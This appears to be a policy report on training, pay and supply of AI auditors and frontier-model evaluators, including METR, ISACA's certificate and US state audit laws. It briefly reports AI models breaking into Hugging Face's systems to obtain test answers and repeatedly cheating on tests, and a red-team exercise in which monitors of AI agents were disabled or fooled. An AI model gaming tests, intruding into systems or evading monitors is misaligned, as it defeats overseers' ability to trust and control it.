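techUK's *Workshop Round up* (2025) reports that a workshop of more than 50 experts in September 2025 came to very similar conclusions, and added that professional bodies should recognise what people learn through experience. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the Ada Lovelace Institute helped run the workshop and presented its own findings there.

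### A certificate for people who are already auditors

ISACA, a private association for IT auditors that also issues the credentials for CMMC assessors, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in May 2025, four months before the roadmap. Britain had not yet begun its skills framework, so ISACA had to decide for itself what AI auditors should know.

Candidates must already hold an audit or accounting qualification. The main one is CISA, ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors. Certified public accountants, chartered accountants and internal auditors can also apply if their work focuses on IT audit or advice. About two months after the launch, ISACA announced the first additional qualifications it would accept in *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*.

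The rules set no minimum amount of study. ISACA sells a review course, a manual, a workshop and a bank of more than 200 practice questions, but candidates only have to pass the exam, pay the fees and accept a code of ethics. They have six months from registration to sit the exam, and can book a slot as little as 48 hours after paying. An experienced auditor could therefore qualify within weeks. For an American accountant, AAIA adds a few months at most to the six years it takes to become a CPA.

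The exam consists of 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours, or 100 seconds for each. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives the weight of each subject:

| Subject | Share of exam | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 33% | Regulation, ethics, privacy |
| AI operations | 46% | Data, development, testing, security threats, incidents |
| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | Planning, sampling, evidence, reports |

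To keep the certificate, holders must complete ten hours of AI-related training a year and maintain their original qualification, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

ISACA reports that more than 151,000 people hold CISA but does not give a figure for AAIA. If only 1% of CISA holders passed the AAIA exam, there would be about 1,500 certified AI auditors, more than CMMC had assessors in August 2026. A shortage of certified AI auditors could therefore end quickly, even while people who can evaluate a frontier model remained scarce.

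ISACA competes with BABL AI and ForHumanity, which also train and certify AI auditors, and with the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which now offers a certificate in AI governance.

### What a short course can and cannot teach

An experienced auditor already knows how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent of the client. A short course can teach the vocabulary of machine learning, the relevant laws and where AI systems commonly go wrong. This is probably enough to check that a developer ran the tests it promised.

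It takes more to judge whether the tests were any good. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused to help with a cyberattack in all 1,000 of its tests. A course can teach an auditor to ask who ran the tests and whether the records are complete. It can also teach the statistics. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

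This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the result is consistent with a model that helps with about three in every thousand requests. But the calculation covers only requests like the ones in the tests, and an attacker would look for different ones. To guess how easily an attacker could find one that works, an auditor needs experience of trying to get round a model's refusals.

Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, likewise said at a conference in May 2025 that people who assess an AI system should, at a minimum, have used such systems and been involved in building them. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants that held the conference, reports that EY tries out AI on its own systems before offering it to clients, which gives staff who are not AI developers some experience of putting a system together. Another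 speaker, Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change, said of AI assurance that "there's no university course for this" and that people have to teach themselves.

Someone with a short-course certificate can still be very useful on a team that includes evaluators. But clients, or the auditors themselves, may overestimate what the certificate shows. Groves and colleagues warn that a person with a general qualification might feel ready to assess AI in a specialised field and wrongly declare a system safe. The issuer of a certificate could test its value by planting faults in an AI system and comparing how many of the faults certified and uncertified auditors find.

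### Certify early or wait for better methods

The best argument for certifying people early is that companies already sell AI audits to clients who cannot judge them. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government unit RTAU, warned of a race to the bottom in which poor certification also destroys trust in good certification. Groves and colleagues add that without a trusted public body to judge quality, companies with other interests could take control of the field.

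Demand may also rise suddenly. ISACA's chief executive, Erik Prusch, expects AI compliance to be like "Sarbanes-Oxley on steroids" (Shepherd, 2026, *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'*). ISACA sells AI audit training, but the comparison is reasonable because accounting firms ran short of experienced staff when the Sarbanes-Oxley audits began.

New York City's law on hiring software shows what can go wrong when a rule fixes a method too soon. The law requires an independent bias audit that compares how often the software selects people from different groups. A program that picked applicants at random would do well on this measure, even though it would be useless to an employer. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed still thought the law was progress, because it made audits more normal. Others feared weak standards would turn audits into a formality.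 Certification could make such a standard harder to replace, because auditors qualified in the old method and companies selling courses in it would lose out if it changed.

Early certificates can also exclude people with skills that audits require. A researcher who has spent years finding faults in frontier models cannot get the AAIA certificate without an audit or accounting qualification. Groves and colleagues give the example of someone who understands how discrimination works in housing markets, and so can design a good fairness test for software that allocates homes. Exclusion does little harm while certificates are voluntary, but a certificate can become necessary even without a law if enough customers ask for it. According to techUK, insurers already consider assurance when deciding what to cover, and some corporate buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

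Britain could avoid much of this by first certifying the parts of the job that are stable. Methods for planning an audit, recording evidence and avoiding conflicts of interest will probably change slowly, but a certificate in testing AI agents might need to expire after a year or two. Experienced outsiders could submit evaluations they had already done instead of taking a course, much as Europe's medical device reviewers could count files they had reviewed under the previous rules.

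### Certificates without a mandate

A good certificate will attract few people if it does not lead to work. Groves and colleagues cite evidence from British regulators that demand for third-party AI assurance has lagged behind supply. One of their interviewees, who works on certifying AI auditors, wanted compulsory yearly audits to begin in 2027, which would have left about two years to build the profession. CMMC's history supports setting a firm date, provided the government keeps to it.

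The government could create some demand as a customer. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS would certify the firms that met them, and public bodies could hire from the list of certified firms. This would bring back the option of approving firms, but only for one kind of work, so the requirements should be easier to write. The institute would need a wider mandate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

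Buckley also thinks purchasing is a good time to check how AI is governed, because most organisations that run critical infrastructure buy their AI instead of building it. She suggests letting several buyers reuse the same evidence. That would reduce the number of assessors Britain needs, though each buyer would still have to check whether its own use creates new risks.

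## Frontier AI evaluators: who they are, what they earn and how they are trained

An experienced auditor can earn a certificate in AI auditing within weeks, but testing the most capable models is closer to research. Few people do it outside the companies that build the models. The best-known independent group is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022. METR studies what AI agents can do on a computer and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

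METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and advertised pay of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Barnes said METR could raise enough money to become many times larger, but that a lack of people was holding it back. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, wanted the whole field to grow tenfold.

Supporters of compulsory audits have the same worry. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff the independent verification organisations that the strongest proposals call for. Training more people may also take longer than many realise.

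### How many evaluators there are

A staff list from about autumn 2026 shows that METR had 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as its leaders and policy team. The number of technical staff is a better guide to how much testing METR can do than its total headcount, though some of the 25 build software or do basic research instead of assessing companies.

Other independent evaluators include Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, which covers biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute is larger than METR, with more than 100 technical staff in 2025. These groups overlap, which makes the supply of evaluators look bigger than it is. The UK institute helps to fund METR and partners with it. The EU AI Office pays METR for technical advice on loss of control. METR also belongs to a consortium around CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. If a new law led all these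 bodies to expand at once, they would compete for many of the same people.

Growth at one organisation does not necessarily increase the total number of experts. Many of METR's earlier staff had worked on AI safety for years before joining and would probably have done related work elsewhere.

The developers' own evaluation teams can't count as independent, so the supply of auditors also depends on how many of their members would leave.

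### Salaries without shares

A METR job advert from late 2023 or soon after offered research engineers between $180,000 and $420,000. The top figure for August 2026 is about 20% higher. The two figures may be for different jobs, so they are only a rough guide to how much pay has risen.

Freeman estimates that a 20% pay rise would increase supply in other professions by 40 to 60%. That probably overstates the response here, because a machine-learning researcher's choice depends on how METR's offer compares with a developer's. METR's pay rise did not make it more attractive if developers raised pay just as fast.

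METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Chris Painter, METR's president, also says that salaries are close to those at the companies, but that METR can't offer shares. Suppose a developer pays $400,000 in salary and grants shares worth another $400,000 a year. If METR matched only the salary, it would be offering half the total. Raising the salary to $800,000 would close the gap, but METR could then employ only half as many people on the same budget.

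Owning shares in an AI company also makes it harder for employees to move into auditing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, so a recruit from Anthropic would have to sell any shares before assessing it. Selling became easier in autumn 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. Employees who are free to sell can remove the conflict of interest, and some will have enough money to care less about their next salary. The listing could therefore bring more senior people into auditing than raising auditors' pay would, at least for a few years.

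Public agencies are much less able to compete on pay. METR's highest advertised salary is nearly six times the top of the FDIC's 2024 pay range for trainee bank examiners. A licensing agency that paid ordinary government salaries would have to rely on people who wanted the work for reasons other than money.

### An incident as a recruitment signal

People are also drawn to the work for reasons other than pay. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. A month earlier, METR had found that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly cheated in complex tests. OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to help investigate the break-in.

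Researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR after the incident. Some may have decided to move earlier, and they are too few to show how the whole occupation responds. Many more seem to share the concern, however. According to 金融界, over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter that July warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it. If 5% of them became independent evaluators, that would add 65 people, more than two and a half times METR's technical staff.

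Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. Painter thinks more company employees might join METR if governments set up a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. He has an interest in saying so, but the number of defence cybersecurity assessors in America did grow rapidly after the Pentagon published its final rule, which somewhat supports his view.

### Ways into the occupation

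In its old advert, METR asked for a lot of experience in Python programming or machine-learning engineering, and some experience with language models, but not for a doctorate or an audit qualification. Cybersecurity, knowledge of fraud and experience of running large models were useful extras. Applicants can now expect some combination of coding tests, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. METR therefore judges what people can do more than how long they have studied, which avoids the main fault of the accountants' 150-hour rule.

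One route into the work is a doctorate, which takes about five years in the United States. In spring 2026 METR hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. Contracting can provide supervised practice and show both sides whether the person suits the job, but hiring contractors as employees adds little to the number of people doing the work, because they were already doing it.

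Short programmes help people with technical skills move into AI safety. ARENA teaches the engineering side in about a month. MATS pairs people with experienced researchers for about three months, so the number of willing mentors limits how many it can take. Both select their participants, so it is hard to judge how much they teach. Even if most participants later work in AI safety, some would have done so anyway. A fair test would compare applicants who were only just accepted with those who only just missed a place.

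Working at an AI developer teaches people things that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as how a company trains a large model and where its own tests tend to fail. Evaluators with this background need little technical training but may have to learn how to record evidence and write conclusions that hold up when the audited company objects.

The table estimates how long people take to reach the point where they can test a frontier model unsupervised.

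| Starting point | Estimated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| School-leaver who takes a doctorate | 10 years | Nine years of study, then up to a year of supervised work |
| School-leaver without a doctorate | 6 to 8 years | A four-year degree, then engineering work and a short programme |
| New doctoral graduate in machine learning | 6 to 12 months | Supervised work only |
| Experienced machine-learning engineer | 3 to 12 months | Supervised work, perhaps after a short programme |

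The years of study are well established, but the months of supervised work are an informed guess, because evaluators have no equivalent of the commission that marks the end of a bank examiner's training. Even with settled rules, Europe's notified bodies need 12 to 18 months to train recruits who already know medical devices. An AI engineer could learn to run existing tests in weeks but still need more than a year to learn to design good new ones.

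Nobody can yet say how long it takes to train someone to lead an audit of a frontier AI developer. The Pentagon's programme requires lead auditors to have five years' experience. METR has existed only since 2022, so a similar rule for AI auditors would exclude anyone who had learned the work there.

Parikh's tenfold growth depends heavily on how long training takes. Suppose the field recruits only experienced engineers, every two evaluators supervise one trainee, 90% of trainees finish and 10% of evaluators leave each year. The field then grows tenfold in about 3.4 years if training takes six months, and in about 7.7 years if it takes a year. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that new evaluators can supervise others from their first day and that qualified applicants never run out.

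### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as its own staff. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun doing this with METR. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

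METR had done something similar earlier in 2026, when one of its researchers spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. An outsider with access only to the finished model could not have found this out.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, however, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

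The first major result under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR saw internal data, interviewed staff and was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

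Redaction also slows the training of evaluators. Accountants learn from published cases of failed audits, but other AI evaluators can't study evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, so the most useful experience stays with the few people who had access to it.

Embedding also takes a lot of people. Several METR staff spent some months assessing Anthropic's research, and they answered one set of questions about one company. The leaders of four other companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI business) have also called for outside evaluators. Placing six METR staff at each of the five companies would take 30 people, more than METR's whole technical staff. One team could not easily serve several companies in turn, because each company would worry about what the team had learned from its competitors.

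Evaluators working inside AI developers may also have little time to train beginners. In the example where training takes six months, if a quarter of all evaluators were inside developers at any given time and supervised nobody, increasing the number of evaluators tenfold would take about 4.6 years instead of 3.4.

Besides METR, Anthropic has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. This spreads the work across different kinds of expertise, but it falls far short of the mathematician Maurice Chiodo's standard that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role. Six people can't do that at a company of Anthropic's size, though they could check particular safety claims.

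Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He said that giving them a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing. If he is right, an audit takes up the time of scarce experts at both the developer and the auditor.

### Auditors and developers from the same circle

The closer auditors get to a company, the harder it may be for them to criticise it. Chiodo imagines auditors who go to Friday night staff drinks and come to think of the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors is a "recipe for cultural capture".

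One remedy is to move evaluators to new postings regularly, but this wastes some of their training. An evaluator who needs three months to learn how a company works spends a quarter of a one-year posting learning, but only a twelfth of a three-year posting. The field probably has too few evaluators to make short postings practical.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this admission and answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He thinks METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

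METR has stronger protections against financial conflicts of interest. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a large amount of free access to the companies' models, and this access would be expensive to replace. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

Gyges is right that a licensing regime couldn't depend on access that a company may withdraw. It is less clear that social ties should disqualify an evaluator. Accounting can have strict independence rules because when one firm must turn down a client, another can take the work. In AI evaluation, the people who know enough to find a serious fault often studied or worked with the people who made it. Excluding all of them could leave the audit to independent evaluators who miss the fault.

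AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, mostly addresses organisations. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment should not depend on the findings. Each company should also embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. A second team with different personal connections is a good check on the first, but it requires more evaluators.

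Large consulting firms could supply people from outside the usual pool of evaluators, but they have a different conflict of interest. A firm as large as Accenture helps many clients adopt AI and may have other business with the developers.

The small circle of evaluators also creates political problems. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and is strongly interested in the dangers of AI. A government that distrusted the movement could refuse to recognise those evaluators. It would then have to find replacements in a pool that is already too small, or accept less experienced people.

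One long-term answer is to train people who have never worked for a developer, as the FDIC does with its bank examiners. This would cost more and take longer, and many would leave for the developers once they were good at the job. Temporarily barring auditors from joining companies they had assessed would reduce that loss, but it would also make auditing less attractive to people who might want to work there later.

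### How fast an evaluator's skills age

Evaluation work changes quickly, as METR's history shows. In its old advert, METR listed its tests of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, first among its achievements. It now also studies whether agents might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity weaknesses among the things AI might one day do, but removed that item because AI can now do it.

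Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long people take to do it. Over six years it doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If the horizon is *L* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

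$$L_t = L\,2^{t/d}$$

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold during two years of training, or 64-fold if it doubled every four months. A test that was difficult when a trainee started could be useless by the time they qualified.

Longer tasks are also more expensive to prepare. METR measures how hard a task is by timing people as they do it, and timing three people on a 200-hour task would take 600 hours of skilled work. The November update includes much longer tasks than before and relies on estimates of how long they would take people.

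Measurement is hardest where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is closing. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Deciding what to test is still a human skill, and probably the part of the job that takes longest to learn.

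Evaluators' sense of how fast AI is progressing can also go out of date. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who is now on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The acceleration was much easier to see with access to models that Anthropic had not released, so evaluators who study only public models may fall behind without knowing it.

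Some skills, such as designing a fair comparison or telling whether a model has cheated, should stay useful for years. The rest need regular retraining. If someone takes six months to learn current methods and 30% of those methods go out of date each year, keeping up takes about eight weeks a year. That is far more than the ten hours of annual training that ISACA asks of certified AI auditors, and it leaves 100 evaluators with the working time of about 85.

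Evaluators also need to follow changes in the software around a model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it had a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. An evaluator who tests only the model might therefore underestimate what it can do, EconoTimes reports.

Developers are giving evaluators less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some testers had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Suppose four people used to spend three working weeks on a model, or 60 working days in total. Doing the same work in four days would take 15 people.

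Even 15 people might not be enough, because evaluators often share a single connection to the model with a usage limit, so extra staff would spend much of their time waiting. Some tests are also expensive. A good test of hacking may need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. When companies restrict access to their models, hiring more evaluators achieves little until a law or contract guarantees them enough time and computing power.

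Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to "stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release is too late, because a dangerous model could cause harm while the company is still training or testing it. Testing during training would give evaluators more time, but it would require people inside every frontier developer for months.

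## Staffing the American audit laws and a future licence for advanced AI

The number of auditors the United States needs depends mostly on which rules it adopts. By early December 2026, Illinois had ordered yearly audits of frontier developers, Massachusetts was considering evaluations every four months, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of the year. Requiring a licence for every new model would take far more people than any of these measures.

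### What Illinois requires

The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing power used for later changes to the model counts towards the 10^26 threshold.

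Such a company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The report must also name everyone who worked on the audit, so Illinois will be able to see whether the same few specialists are working on several audits.

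The required qualifications are easy to meet. Levi and colleagues say the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the text the Illinois General Assembly passed requires only experience of employing or contracting people who have it. A large accounting firm that has hired two or three such specialists could probably qualify. The law is stricter about independence. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

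Auditors have slightly more time to prepare than the 2028 date suggests. A developer's duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins on the same day as its duty to hire an auditor, so at first the auditor will have little conduct to examine. The law also sets no deadline for the report. If the first reports arrive in late 2028, someone who begins a year's training in 2027 could still help write them.

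A developer that fails to get the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. The penalty alone therefore gives a company of this size little reason to compete for scarce auditors, though the company may worry more about its reputation.

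People thinking of becoming auditors also have to judge whether the requirement will last. A California bill with an audit requirement failed in 2024, and New York's legislators dropped theirs before the governor signed the final law, according to Irwin. Neither state requires audits today, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires audits at least as strict as the state's. Congress could still override the state law, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

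### Bills and promises

| Measure | Assessment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yearly compliance audit | In force from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Massachusetts bill | Yearly compliance audit, plus a risk evaluation about every four months | The two chambers were negotiating a joint text in mid-November |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly compliance audit, plus continual assessment of the very largest developers | Unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 |
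| White House Accord | An outside auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary, signed by six companies |

The Massachusetts bill would create much more work for auditors than the Illinois law. Its auditors would see models before release, question the company and recommend changes. They would also judge how dangerous the models are, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises. If the FRONTIER Act lapses with the current Congress, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

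The accord requires SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to each hire an auditor by 31 December but sets no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the same date, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety. The companies may therefore be recruiting from the same small pool as their auditors.

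Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that these definitions are missing. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone. Without a standard for auditors' work, we can infer little from a hiring deadline about how many capable auditors exist.

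### A staffing estimate

The number of full-time staff that a rule requires is approximately

$$S = \frac{D \times E \times T \times M/12}{u}$$

where *D* is the number of developers, *E* the number of assessments each receives a year, *T* the size of the team, *M* the months an assessment takes and *u* the share of working time that staff spend on assessments. The rest goes on training, holidays, finding clients and keeping up with new methods.

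Suppose the rule covers eight developers, perhaps the six that signed the accord plus Microsoft and Amazon. Under the Massachusetts bill, each would have four assessments a year, one compliance audit and three risk evaluations. If ten people spend three months on each assessment, and staff spend 70% of their time on assessments, the country needs about 114 full-time auditors. Illinois will soon provide a better figure for *D*, the number of developers, because it must publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements from January 2027.

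*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, helps estimate the other inputs. It defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor can see and how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through an outside connection, some internal information and the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 |
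| 2, moderate | Several months | Internal documents, logs, staff interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Technical checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year and level 3 possibly in early 2027, if people invested enough in the methods.

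These costs give a rough idea of how much labour each level takes. If an auditor costs $500,000 a year including overheads, close to METR's highest advertised salary, the cost of a level 1 assessment would pay for 0.6 to 1.2 years of one person's work, and that of a level 2 assessment for at least two years. Ten people working for three months do 2.5 years of work, costing $1.25 million, so the example of 114 staff is consistent with level 2.

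The next table varies the rule. For continuous oversight, it assumes two teams of six at each company, because level 3 requires more than one auditor and METR now has six employees based at Anthropic. The last two rows assume that each developer releases a major model every two months.

| Rule | Developers | Assessments each per year | Years of work per assessment | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
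| Illinois audit at level 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Illinois audit at level 2 | 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 29 |
| Massachusetts bill at level 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Massachusetts bill at level 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 114 |
| Continuous oversight at level 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 137 |
| Licence for every major release | 8 | 6 | 2.5 | 171 |
| The same licence with a lower threshold | 40 | 6 | 2.5 | 857 |

The number of staff needed varies by a factor of more than 150, mainly because legislators can choose how many companies to cover, how often to assess them and how thoroughly. Illinois could probably staff its audits with people who already do this kind of work, but a licence covering 40 developers would need a new profession.

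At the lower estimate of 114 auditors, money matters less than the supply of trained people. At $500,000 each, 114 auditors would cost $57 million a year, and 857 would cost about $430 million. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June 2026, would provide $100 million a year for twice-yearly audits, according to *The Auditor* on the blog thesythesis.ai. That would pay for about 200 auditors.

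These totals leave out the government staff needed to read the auditors' reports, decide on the licence and defend the decision in court. A government may also want its employees to test for the most sensitive dangers, such as help with nuclear weapons, because private auditors lack the necessary secret information. The United States employs thousands of people to regulate nuclear safety and medicines. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, but it could still need hundreds of staff if it did much of the auditing itself. Some of them would replace private auditors counted in the table.

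### Peaks and specialists

Eight Illinois audits at level 2 need 29 full-time staff if the companies spread them across the year, but 80 people must be available at once if all eight companies want their audits in the same three months. A state could avoid much of this increase by giving each company a different month.

A licensing agency has less control over its workload because developers decide when to release models. If it had just enough staff for the average month, applications would pile up whenever several companies released models at the same time. If an agency could handle 40 applications a year and received 48, 16 would be waiting after two years, and a new applicant would wait almost five months for its review to begin.

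Only some of the team need to be experts in frontier models. If three in ten must be able to test them, the Massachusetts schedule requires about 34 such evaluators among its 114 staff. In the earlier example, where evaluators take a year to train, their number grows by 35% a year, so 25 evaluators in January 2027 would become 34 a year later.

METR alone has about 25 technical staff. They already have other work, so they could not all become statutory auditors, but other organisations employ evaluators too. The Massachusetts schedule therefore looks demanding but possible by 2028, unless developers and foreign governments hire most of the same people, which could happen. Fortune (2026) reports that European guidance already asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. The same specialists therefore have work in Europe.

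With the same share of specialists, the licence that covers 40 developers would need about 257 of them. A pool of 34 specialists growing at 35% a year would take nearly seven years to reach that number, so a country that started with 34 in January 2028 would have enough in late 2034.

### Why some people think licensing would fail

Even a country with plenty of assessors might be unwise to license AI. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments cannot keep powerful AI in a few approved hands for long. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. They also think restricting AI to a few companies reduces competition and makes society depend on those companies' defences. They would rather make society resilient to misuse, wherever the AI comes from.

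If their argument is right, the staffing problem will get worse. Suppose the number of developers above a fixed threshold doubles every year. A licence that covers eight companies today would cover 64 in three years, and the staff needed for six releases from each company would rise from 171 to about 1,370. The pool of evaluators in the example grows by only 35% a year, so it would fall further and further behind.

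A government could raise the threshold as AI improves. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best, which would keep the number of developers covered fairly small. But under that definition, a model as dangerous as one the agency had refused to license could become legal without a licence once it was more than a year behind.

Whether that matters depends on the danger. A model skilled enough to help someone build a biological weapon is still skilled enough after better models appear. A licence would then only delay the danger, and its value would depend on how society used the time, for example to improve its defences against disease. If the main danger is losing control of the most capable systems, a moving threshold makes more sense, because older systems would be easier to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against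 a permanent ban on unlicensed models than against a licence that delays the most advanced ones.

Their concern about competition is harder to answer while assessors are scarce. A five-month wait would hurt a start-up with one product more than a company that can sell its previous model in the meantime. Large companies can also afford specialists to prepare their applications. An agency could reserve some of its assessors for new companies, but this would make the large companies wait longer.

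### Why a drug-style approval fits AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, whose research linked FDA staffing to faster drug reviews, has also considered whether AI should have approval regulation, which makes a company experiment on its product before a government decides whether it may be sold. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that a simple form of it would fit frontier AI badly.

One difficulty is defining the product. A drug keeps the same chemical formula after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model, change its safety filters or connect it to new tools, and other companies can build products on top of it. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the harms are too uncertain for ordinary risk estimates and could spread from one system or user to others. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise finds little agreement about what the key risks are or how they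 might arise.

Checking changes made to models after release could add a lot of work. Suppose eight developers together release 48 models a year and make ten important changes to each. If two people need two weeks to check each change, the checks would take 1,920 person-weeks a year and require about 53 more full-time staff. An agency that skipped these checks would need fewer staff, but the system people were using might differ from the one it had approved.

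Brundage and colleagues propose dealing with this by attaching conditions to each audit conclusion, such as the version of the model and its safety settings. If a condition was no longer met, the certificate would be invalid until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review new releases when they happened and monitor the fastest changes automatically. This would need a permanent staff instead of a team that leaves after issuing a certificate.

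Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they think governments could first learn from lighter rules and better tests. The Illinois audits could provide some of that experience, though regulators will learn more from them about whether companies follow their own rules than about which models are too dangerous to release.

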